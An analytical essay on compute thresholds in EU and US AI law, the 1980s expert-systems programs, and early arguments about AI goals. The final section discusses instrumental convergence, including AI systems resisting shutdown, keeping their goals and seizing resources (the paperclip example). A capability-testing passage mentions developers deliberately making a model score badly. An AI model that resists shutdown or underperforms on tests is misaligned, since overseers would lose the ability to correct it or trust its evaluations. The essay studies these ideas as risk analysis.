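In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. This suited a time when developers built most systems for one job. But the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could both rank job applicants and filter spam, so it had no single intended purpose.

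European governments and legislators responded by adding rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023 they agreed to identify the most advanced ones by the number of operations used to train them. Under the final Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would take a year to reach 10^25.

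The 2021 proposal assumed that each AI system has a purpose. The final Act replaced that assumption with another, that the most dangerous models come from very large training runs.

A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine the provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

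American rules mostly use a line ten times higher:

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
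| California Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. In July 2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that at least 201 models had been trained with that much computation. The duties at this level concern documentation and copyright, not tests for dangerous abilities.

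### A cheap way to choose which models to examine

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before knowing what they can do. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain why training compute is convenient for this. Developers estimate it when they plan a training run, and an outsider could check their figure against the chip use that cloud companies already record for billing. Cost also rises with training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which is far more than most university laboratories can spend on one model.

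A total of this kind also avoids the main flaw of the MTOPS limits on supercomputers, which rated each machine separately. A developer who splits a training run among many small machines still performs the same number of operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes thresholds at length but grants that the count doesn't depend on the hardware. But the unit could still cause trouble, because future systems may do a different kind of arithmetic, so Heim and Koessler advise the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations". The American rules already cover whole-number arithmetic as well.

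The more important claim, that compute indicates danger, depends on three links. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, along a fairly smooth curve. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, but these sometimes improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Because none of these links is exact, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

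They defend training compute as an initial filter. In their scheme, compute determines which companies must notify the government and test their models, and the test results then determine which safeguards are necessary. The EU partly follows this approach by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise gives as the main reason for using thresholds that they make it easy to identify models in advance.

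This defense works much better for harmless models above the line, whose developers have to do some tests and paperwork, than for dangerous models below it, which may never reach the stage at which anyone tests them. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the models above, but somebody has to notice the model first.

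How often that will happen depends on whether the link between compute and ability holds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer when GPT-4 was still a leading model, defends thresholds on the grounds that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Those models all came from one paradigm. Hooker argues that a new architecture can change how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and so make any threshold irrelevant. Heim and Koessler agree that compute would become a less useful indicator if something replaced deep learning, but they expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

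### Two calculations

Gradual progress can overtake a threshold without any change of paradigm. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months. An ability that needs C operations today will need C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. Setting this equal to C/10 gives the time for a tenfold drop:

t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32h

If the requirement halves every 12 months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 3.3 years. If it halves every eight months, the same drop will take about 2.2 years. The 2024 estimate that Barnett cites, a threefold improvement each year, is slightly faster than halving every eight months.

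The same formula applies to the EU's threshold. An ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, would need about 1.3 × 10^24 in December 2026 at the slower rate and about 4 × 10^23 at the faster one. A developer could then match the models that worried the negotiators while staying well below the threshold.

This is a serious failure only if those models were dangerous. GPT-4, which Pistillo and colleagues put at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was above the threshold, and its wide use has not led to a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause one. Heim and Koessler therefore think regulators might reasonably raise a threshold as they learn which models are safe, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

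A second calculation, based on the human brain, bears on a larger change from today's architectures. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. One of his methods gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17, and he saw a small chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

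Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. A learner running at 10^15 FLOP per second for that long would use

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's and New York's. That much computation would cost about $700,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The learner would cross only one threshold that still applies, the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and only if it produced language, images or video.

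The answer depends on the estimate of how fast the brain computes. At 10^13 FLOP per second, the total is about 10^22 FLOP. At 10^17 it is about 10^26, which is above the EU's threshold and almost exactly at the American ones. At 10^21 the learner would need far more computation than any of these thresholds.

A newborn's brain is the product of evolution, and researchers who wanted an equally good starting point would have to find it themselves, perhaps after thousands of failed experiments. Those experiments would not necessarily bring the resulting model under the law, because estimates of training compute usually include only the final run that produced the model.

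Nobody has built such a learner, so the calculation can't be used to predict when one might appear. But it counts against the idea that human-level ability must require 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes, who expects a brain-like paradigm, would say these thresholds were designed for the wrong kind of AI. Someone who expects LLMs to reach human level first could reply that regulators should deal with the systems that exist, and lower the thresholds if evidence appears of a method that needs less computation.

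### More thinking after training

The thresholds set by the EU and the states exclude the computation that a reasoning model uses to answer questions. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this computation with the computation used in training.

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

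If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much inference as usual, its effective total is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold could then perform like one far above every threshold in the table.

The figure of 0.7 is a rough average. Earlier research found that a tenfold increase in inference often had the same effect as increasing pretraining by between half an order of magnitude and a full one. In the example, that range gives estimates from 10^26 to 10^28. The method also stops working if the model reaches a plateau where more inference no longer helps. Ord notes that a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of most of the extra computation.

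Plateaus have been getting easier to avoid. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. According to Ord, OpenAI then showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. That demonstration used puzzles with clear answers, and Ord says extra inference helps most where someone can verify the solution. Extra inference may therefore increase the danger of cyberattacks, where an attacker can test whether an attack works, more than the danger of political manipulation.

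Adding inference to the threshold would change what the law regulates. As Ord explains, current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on how somebody uses the model. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a homework question and above it when it spends a week searching for a software flaw. Ord suggests a lower pretraining threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models that have also been trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

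Heavy inference is expensive, which helps regulators. An attacker could afford 10,000 times the normal amount of inference for a few important tasks, but not for millions.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Heim and Koessler recommend leaving out of the count any compute that developers use to train a model further after pretraining. In 2024 this later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and they knew of only one model, a small robotics system, where the figure exceeded 14 percent. Counting it would have made little difference and would have required a new measurement for every adjusted version.

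Reinforcement learning has weakened that argument. Ord quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason became "a new focus of scaling" in 2024. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed California's threshold, because that law counts later training by the developer. The same model would stay below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's method.

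Even a complete count of training compute would not make pretraining and reinforcement learning equivalent. The scaling laws behind the thresholds relate pretraining compute to prediction errors. They do not measure how much ability or danger the same amount of compute would produce in reinforcement learning.

Distillation also weakens the link between ability and training compute. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce many answers, then trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without the computation used to train the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a way for developers to stay below a threshold with models of comparable ability. The AI Act counts computation used to produce artificial training data, but training the teacher usually takes much more. New York's legislature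 tried to close this gap in a bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered students of frontier models if their distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

Distillation requires a teacher model, though, and one from a leading company would probably have crossed the compute threshold itself. Regulators would then have had a chance to learn about its dangerous abilities before anyone copied them. Distillation is therefore less of a threat to the filter than an architecture that reaches the same ability without relying on a large model at any stage, unless the teacher's developer is outside the law's reach.

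Developers can also combine distillation with long reasoning. Ord explains the process using AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. A network suggested promising moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead. The combination was stronger than the network alone, but slower. The developers then trained the network to predict the slower system's choices directly, and repeated the cycle with the improved network.

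If this worked as well for general-purpose models, a developer could keep improving a small model by having it think at length and then learn from its best answers. Many real tasks lack a reliable score like the win or loss that ends a game of Go. But where the method did work, most of the computation would go into producing answers, so the amount used in pretraining would be a poor guide to the model's final ability.

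### Lines that catch too many models

A fixed threshold can also cover more and more models that nobody has reason to fear. As chips become cheaper and companies spend more, training runs that were exceptional when legislators set the threshold become ordinary. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and that two had used more than 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

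The forecast starts with a projection of the world's total AI computing, sets aside a share for training new models, and divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Its 90 percent ranges are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Some of these models would never be sold in Europe, so the forecast is not a direct count of regulated models. It also assumes companies will keep dividing their computing in roughly the same way, which may not hold if they shift to smaller models that think for longer.

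Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold for training computation within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

A model's training compute can also be high for reasons that have little to do with danger. Hooker points out that a developer needs more compute for each language a model covers, so a single threshold may penalize companies that serve many languages. The revoked US order set a special limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one protein model used about six times that much without appearing any riskier than earlier models, and that a developer could have avoided the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training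 data.

Changing the threshold can't correct both errors, because lowering it to catch efficient models would also bring in many more harmless ones, and raising it to spare harmless models would miss more of the efficient ones. A regulator could be making both errors at once, with hundreds of routine models above the threshold and one unusual, dangerous model below it.

### Repairs and their own assumptions

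The smallest change is to keep the threshold and update it. The Commission already has the power to change the EU's threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews and continuing assessment by expert groups. It also suggests that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. Updates work if efficiency improves steadily and officials can observe it. If a new architecture suddenly cut the computation required a hundredfold, officials might learn of it only after someone had used it.

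The threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would solve the problem of covering too many. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and combining it with an index of several measures of risk.

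However, tying the threshold to the largest training run strengthens the architectural assumption. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If the largest run then quadrupled, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. The rule would no longer cover a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though the model would be no safer, and the imagined learner at 10^24 would be even further below the threshold.

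Some researchers would instead measure "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as the number of calculations. If a new method needs an eighth as much compute as the 2023 method for the same performance, 10^25 FLOP used with the new method counts as 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. This works well for gradual progress, but someone has to choose the performance test that determines the conversion rate. Error in predicting text would be a reasonable test for comparing two LLMs, but useless for comparing an LLM with a world model, which may never predict text.

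Capability tests avoid this by examining what a model can do. They could apply to any architecture, but a test designer still has to guess what form a dangerous ability will take. Written questions about viruses would reveal little about a system that designs proteins but cannot hold a conversation. Pistillo and colleagues add that small changes in a question can alter the result, that it is hard to prove an ability is absent, and that developers could deliberately make a model score badly. Tests also come after training, and a regulator that relied on them alone would have to test every model or find another way to choose which ones to test.

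The remaining proposals regulate companies instead of models. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that companies have a natural incentive to get under a compute threshold, because they already want to spend less on compute. Few companies want to become smaller, so they have less reason to get under a threshold based on company size. American banking law already imposes different rules on banks of different sizes, and California and New York now combine a compute threshold with a revenue test.

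A rule based only on company size would still work after many changes in technology. If OpenAI or Google replaced its LLMs with something else, its legal duties could stay the same without a new definition of a frontier model. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball says the threshold in the 2023 US order was acceptable for the limited purpose of getting four leading companies to talk to the government. A rule about companies could serve that purpose without a compute threshold.

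Revenue is a poor guide to who might invent a new paradigm, though. A young research company such as LeCun's AMI Labs could spend a great deal on research before its revenue reached $500 million a year. A test based on research spending would cover such a company, but neither that test nor one based on revenue would cover a small team with $700,000 and a much better algorithm.

The number of people who use a model could serve as another trigger. The Commission's research center has proposed measuring this, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Whatever the model's architecture, this trigger makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad advice to millions of people, but it would miss a system for designing pathogens that has only one user.

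| Repair | Assumption about the technology | Change that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular updates to the number | Efficiency improves slowly enough to observe | A sudden drop in the compute needed |
| A line relative to the largest run | Dangerous models stay close to the largest ones | A small system with unusual abilities |
| Effective compute | One test can fairly compare old and new methods | A system that learns something other than text |
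| Capability tests | Testers know which systems to examine and what to look for | An unknown developer or an unfamiliar ability |
| Rules for large companies | Dangerous AI takes a great deal of money | Cheap training by a small group |
| Number of users | Harm grows with use | One person using a powerful system |

Combining several triggers would cover more cases. A large company could have duties regardless of what it builds, a smaller one could become subject to the rules if it trains a very large model, and the government could designate any other model that performs well enough on tests. This would handle most changes the leading companies might make to their own systems.

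The combination would still depend on providers reporting their figures honestly. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Such checks would be much harder if a developer could train a dangerous system on a few rented chips.

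## Expert systems and the forecasts of the 1980s

A compute threshold makes sense only if an AI system gets its abilities from training. In the early 1980s, many leading AI researchers instead expected specialists to explain what they knew and programmers to write it down as rules. They thought progress would depend on how many people could do this work. The Japanese and American governments together spent more than a billion dollars on programs that relied partly on this idea. It also shaped what people feared.

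### A small expert system

An expert system has two main parts. Its knowledge base holds rules, often in the form "if these things are true, conclude this." Its inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case. A system for diagnosing cars might include these four rules:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak and more than five years old, replace it.
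3. If the battery is weak and no more than five years old, test the alternator that charges it.
4. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are bright, the starter motor is faulty.

Suppose a driver reports that the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is seven years old. The inference engine checks every rule against these facts. Only rule 1 matches, so it adds a new fact, that the battery is weak. When it checks the rules again, rule 2 now matches, and it recommends a new battery. Programmers call this forward chaining. The inference engine can also work backward from a possible conclusion, prompting the driver for the facts needed to confirm it. Either way, it can list the rules it used, so a mechanic can check the reasoning.

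Now suppose the car is standing in flood water. The engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, so the system recommends a new battery as confidently as before. A mechanic would notice the water, but the system has no rule about it. Researchers call this kind of failure brittleness.

A programmer could add a rule about floods, but would also have to change rule 1 to exclude flooded cars. Such repairs get harder as the system grows. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules that might conflict, or about 113,000 for 475 rules and 450 million for 30,000. Although most pairs are unrelated, somebody has to find the related ones.

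### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led the team that built DENDRAL in the 1960s. DENDRAL identified molecules from laboratory measurements, using rules that the team learned by interviewing scientists. As Roland and Shiman (2002) explain in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American program, Feigenbaum concluded that a system's success depended more on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge than on its method of reasoning. He called this the "knowledge principle."

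Early commercial results seemed to support him. By the mid-1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON, an expert system that matched computer parts to customers' orders, was saving it $40 million a year. Companies lured students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000.

If Feigenbaum was right, the main limit on AI would be the supply of people to write rules. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a new program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set a goal of systems with 30,000 rules. At MYCIN's rate, one such system would take more than 1,200 person-years.

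DARPA identified getting knowledge from experts as the slowest step in building expert systems. It also warned of a shortage of people trained in AI, and planned software that would collect knowledge directly from experts, text and data. But it expected people to supply most of a machine's knowledge. Later writers on AI risk similarly pictured programmers writing a machine's goals.

### Japan, DARPA and the Lisp machines

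Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers with many processors that would reason from large stores of knowledge, using programs written as logical statements. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical steps per second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* described a team of 40 researchers led by Kazuhiro Fuchi. The government spent more than $400 million, and the project produced five prototype machines and useful research on logic programming. But it failed commercially, and ordinary computers eventually overtook its specialized ones.

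DARPA started Strategic Computing in 1983. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and by 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion. The plan included research on chips and software, as well as three military applications to show what the technology could do.

| Part of the program | Target in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, and general software that could serve many applications | Useful tools, but each application still needed its own software |
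| Driverless land vehicle | Up to 60 km/h, using about 6,500 rules | Computer vision fell short, and planners scaled back its goals in 1987 |
| Assistant for fighter pilots | Real-time help with flying and tactics | Worked in simulations but never entered service |
| Battle management for aircraft carrier groups | About 20,000 rules | The Pacific Fleet got a system for simulating naval campaigns |
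| Speech recognition | 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 | Met |

The pilots' assistant came close enough to its goal to interest the Air Force. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the assistant combined five expert systems for mission planning, aircraft status, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work. The planners expected faster computers to close that gap.

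Private companies made a related bet on hardware. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics sold machines designed for the language. DARPA also gave Texas Instruments $6 million to fit a Lisp processor on one chip, on condition that the company spend the same amount on software.

### Why the forecasts failed

DARPA hoped to avoid building every expert system from scratch, so it paid two young California companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop general tools that a programmer could load with knowledge of any subject. Both companies produced software that people used, but neither produced the general tool DARPA wanted.

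Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through principles that carried over to other tasks. He told both companies to expect no further support once their contracts ended. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, came to a similar view, writing in 1993 that the technology of the day "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence."

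Brittleness also proved harder to fix than DARPA expected. Its plan described a radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically. When four enemy planes flew in together and then split up in different directions, the radar aimed at the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers needed several days to diagnose the problem, write a solution and fly it to the front. DARPA presented expert systems as the answer because people could change their rules quickly. That would have shortened the repair, but the radar would still have lost the planes first, and someone would still have had to think of the missing rule. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* notes that expert systems needed massive amounts of common-sense knowledge, the kind a mechanic uses when noticing a flood.

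Maintenance was a continuing expense even for successful expert systems. Digital kept introducing new products, so its engineers had to keep revising XCON's rules. A system that learned from examples would need updating too, but nobody would have to work out by hand how each new fact affected the old rules.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, as general-purpose workstations became more powerful. Makers of ordinary processors could spread the cost of each improvement over far more customers. Many of those customers also wanted AI software that worked with their other programs. General Motors, which had invested in Teknowledge, insisted that the company write its expert systems in C, a common general-purpose language.

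Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, sat on a Defense Department panel that reviewed DARPA's program. In the panel's 1984 report, he recommended investing in small, powerful computers that the market was already improving. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

### What the programs achieved

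Speech recognition is the best argument against calling Strategic Computing a failure. DARPA had canceled earlier work on speech recognition in the 1970s for lack of progress. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognize 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy, and by the end of the program other systems recognized 10,000. Research on understanding written language also exceeded its targets.

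These speech systems got much of their knowledge in a new way, from data. Researchers used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to produce a given signal. They also counted which words tend to follow each other, so that a system hearing "turn" would expect "right" and not "write." Today's LLMs also predict words from the words before them, on a vastly larger scale. So the most successful part of the program already relied on learning from data, while its planners still considered expert systems among its most important technologies.

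Expert systems also survived, in a more modest role. The US Commerce Department estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, and Hayes-Roth thought systems built on expert knowledge had a secure place in industry. Successful systems tended to stop being called AI. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, had helped develop software for an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked him how much AI was in it, he answered "none." Roland and Shiman explain that Newell no longer counted anything as AI once it had found a practical use.

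*ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The driverless vehicle fits that description. DARPA's prize races in the 2000s led to the first self-driving cars, which, like the computer utility, arrived much later than planned.

### The fear of losing a race

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, a technology invented in the United States, and that Americans had not noticed. COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for computer users, described the book as "a call to arms" about whether the United States could survive as a technological nation. Feigenbaum told a congressional committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable."

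The fear was partly reasonable because Japanese companies were already taking much of the market for memory chips. But those who extrapolated from chips to AI assumed that the same strengths would matter in both. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Even so, Roland and Shiman found that the Japanese threat was the argument that most persuaded Congress. One senior congressional aide urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

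The threat model depends less on a particular technology than the remedy does. A country can lose an important industry to a rival whatever kind of computer is involved, but matching the rival's program helps only if the rival has chosen the right technology. Japan's specialized machines did not give it control of computing, and American companies did better with the ordinary microprocessors and software that Brooks had recommended building on.

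### The fear of relying on machines in war

Other critics worried about what would happen if Strategic Computing succeeded. In a 1984 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that an AI system, like any computer system, could act wrongly in situations its designers had not foreseen. They therefore opposed relying on such systems for decisions that could have devastating results. All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of concern about nuclear war. Its members also asked who would write the rules of engagement for a robot tank, and how it would recognize friendly soldiers or children.

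Critics could cite DARPA's own plan, in which the agency said that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to depend almost completely on automated systems because people could not react fast enough. The agency also admitted that such a system would face very complex and unpredictable situations. When senators asked Cooper whether a president would have time to make an informed decision before the system fired, he dismissed the question as hypothetical.

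David Parnas, who had served on a government panel on computing for missile defense, made a related argument in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985). His objections applied to any kind of software. He argued that programmers could not know what an attack would look like and could never test the system in a real one.

| Claim | Is it tied to rule-based programs? |
|---|---|
| A shortage of people to write rules will hold AI back | Yes, because systems that learn from data do not need those people |
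| The system will fail when no rule fits the situation | Partly, because a system without written rules can also meet a situation nobody prepared it for |
| A robot weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians | Partly, because better vision would reduce mistakes but not decide who is a lawful target |
| Nobody can test the system in a real nuclear war | No, because this depends on the war and not on the program |
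| A fast automatic response leaves no time for human judgment | No, because this depends on the speed of the missiles and the authority people give the machine |

The critics wanted to keep people in charge of the gravest decisions, a remedy that also did not depend on how the machine worked. But their argument was incomplete because people can misjudge an unfamiliar attack too, especially with only minutes to decide. The case against automation needs to compare how well people and machines would judge such an attack. The United States never deployed the missile defense the critics feared, so events did not settle the question.

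### Whether these failures are typical

People remember the computer utility, the supercomputer limits and the expert systems boom partly because they went wrong, so these cases can show how an extrapolation fails but not how often this happens. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on broader evidence, a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, experts' predictions varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

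Poor timing therefore seems to be normal. Some forecasts in the database could still be right, such as a 2010 prediction that human-level AI was 20 years away. The dates for human-level AI that the database covers are also harder to get right than a plan for a particular machine.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous predictions in detail, and some did well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, correctly warned in 1965 that the era's optimism would fade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from the 1990s were surprisingly accurate when volunteers checked them. The worst failure came from the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. An informed observer of the 1950s would have had most reason to trust them, but they thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language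 and forming concepts.

Strategic Computing allows a fairer comparison, because the same planners forecast progress in both hardware and expert systems. The Good Science Project found that computers improved about as fast as the planners had expected. Armstrong and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from more work and money, from insight, which requires new ideas. Grind is much easier to predict, and their main example is Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

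That distinction helps only if forecasters can tell in advance which kind of problem they have. Building an intelligent machine looked like grind to someone who believed the knowledge principle in 1983, because it seemed to need only more people writing more rules.

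## Where an AI's goals are assumed to come from

Even writers who worried about machines far more capable than expert systems often assumed that a programmer would supply the goal. Their arguments remain the best-known case for expecting a powerful AI to be dangerous. Some steps in those arguments would hold for any machine that pursues goals, but others depend on a programmer supplying the goal, a method the leading developers no longer use.

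### The arguments before language models

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers prevented it. He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal.

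| Argument | Step | Does it concern architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Premise: intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach goals | No, this is a definition |
| | Premise: that skill does not determine which goals to have | No |
| | Conclusion: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal | Holds for any architecture |
| Instrumental convergence | Premise: the system picks actions by how well they serve its goal | Yes |
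| | Premise: staying on, keeping the same goal and having more resources help with most goals | No |
| | Conclusion: with most goals, the system will seek these things unless something prevents it | Holds for any system that pursues goals |
| Catastrophe by default | Premise: the system has one goal from the start and keeps it | Yes |
| | Premise: the goal leaves out most of what people care about | Yes |
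| | Premise: the system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop | Partly, since some designs may improve faster than others |
| | Conclusion: the system takes what people need and uses it for its goal | Holds only if all three premises do |

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts a version in which the machine's goal is to make exactly one million. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Another check might raise its confidence slightly above 99.9999 percent, and since nothing else has any value to the machine, it will use any amount of resources to check again. Without ever malfunctioning, it ends up turning the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

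The paperclip story works only if the machine has a single goal, is never sure enough that it has met that goal, and doesn't care what its makers obviously meant. Those are assumptions about how its makers built it. A machine that had picked up a few hundred ordinary human concerns would deliver the paperclips and stop.

The AI Frontiers essay describes a stronger form of orthogonality, in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The thesis in the table is weaker, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often developers will produce them. Bostrom had a more practical reason to expect a bad goal. A programmer in a hurry would choose a simple one, and computing the digits of pi is much easier to code than human happiness. Bostrom also discussed machines that would learn human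 values, but the worry about simple goals is the part of the argument that most clearly dates from a time when people expected to write goals by hand.

### How much follows from a random goal

In a 2024 paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. He granted that an AI's desires might be random and asked which choices would then become more likely. He found tendencies to keep the same desires, to leave less to chance and to keep options open. He found no general tendency toward the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes gathering resources.

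A small example shows why machines with very different goals would tend to prefer keeping their options open. Suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3/4 chance that its favorite is one of the three that require staying on. With 99 later options, the chance is 99/100.

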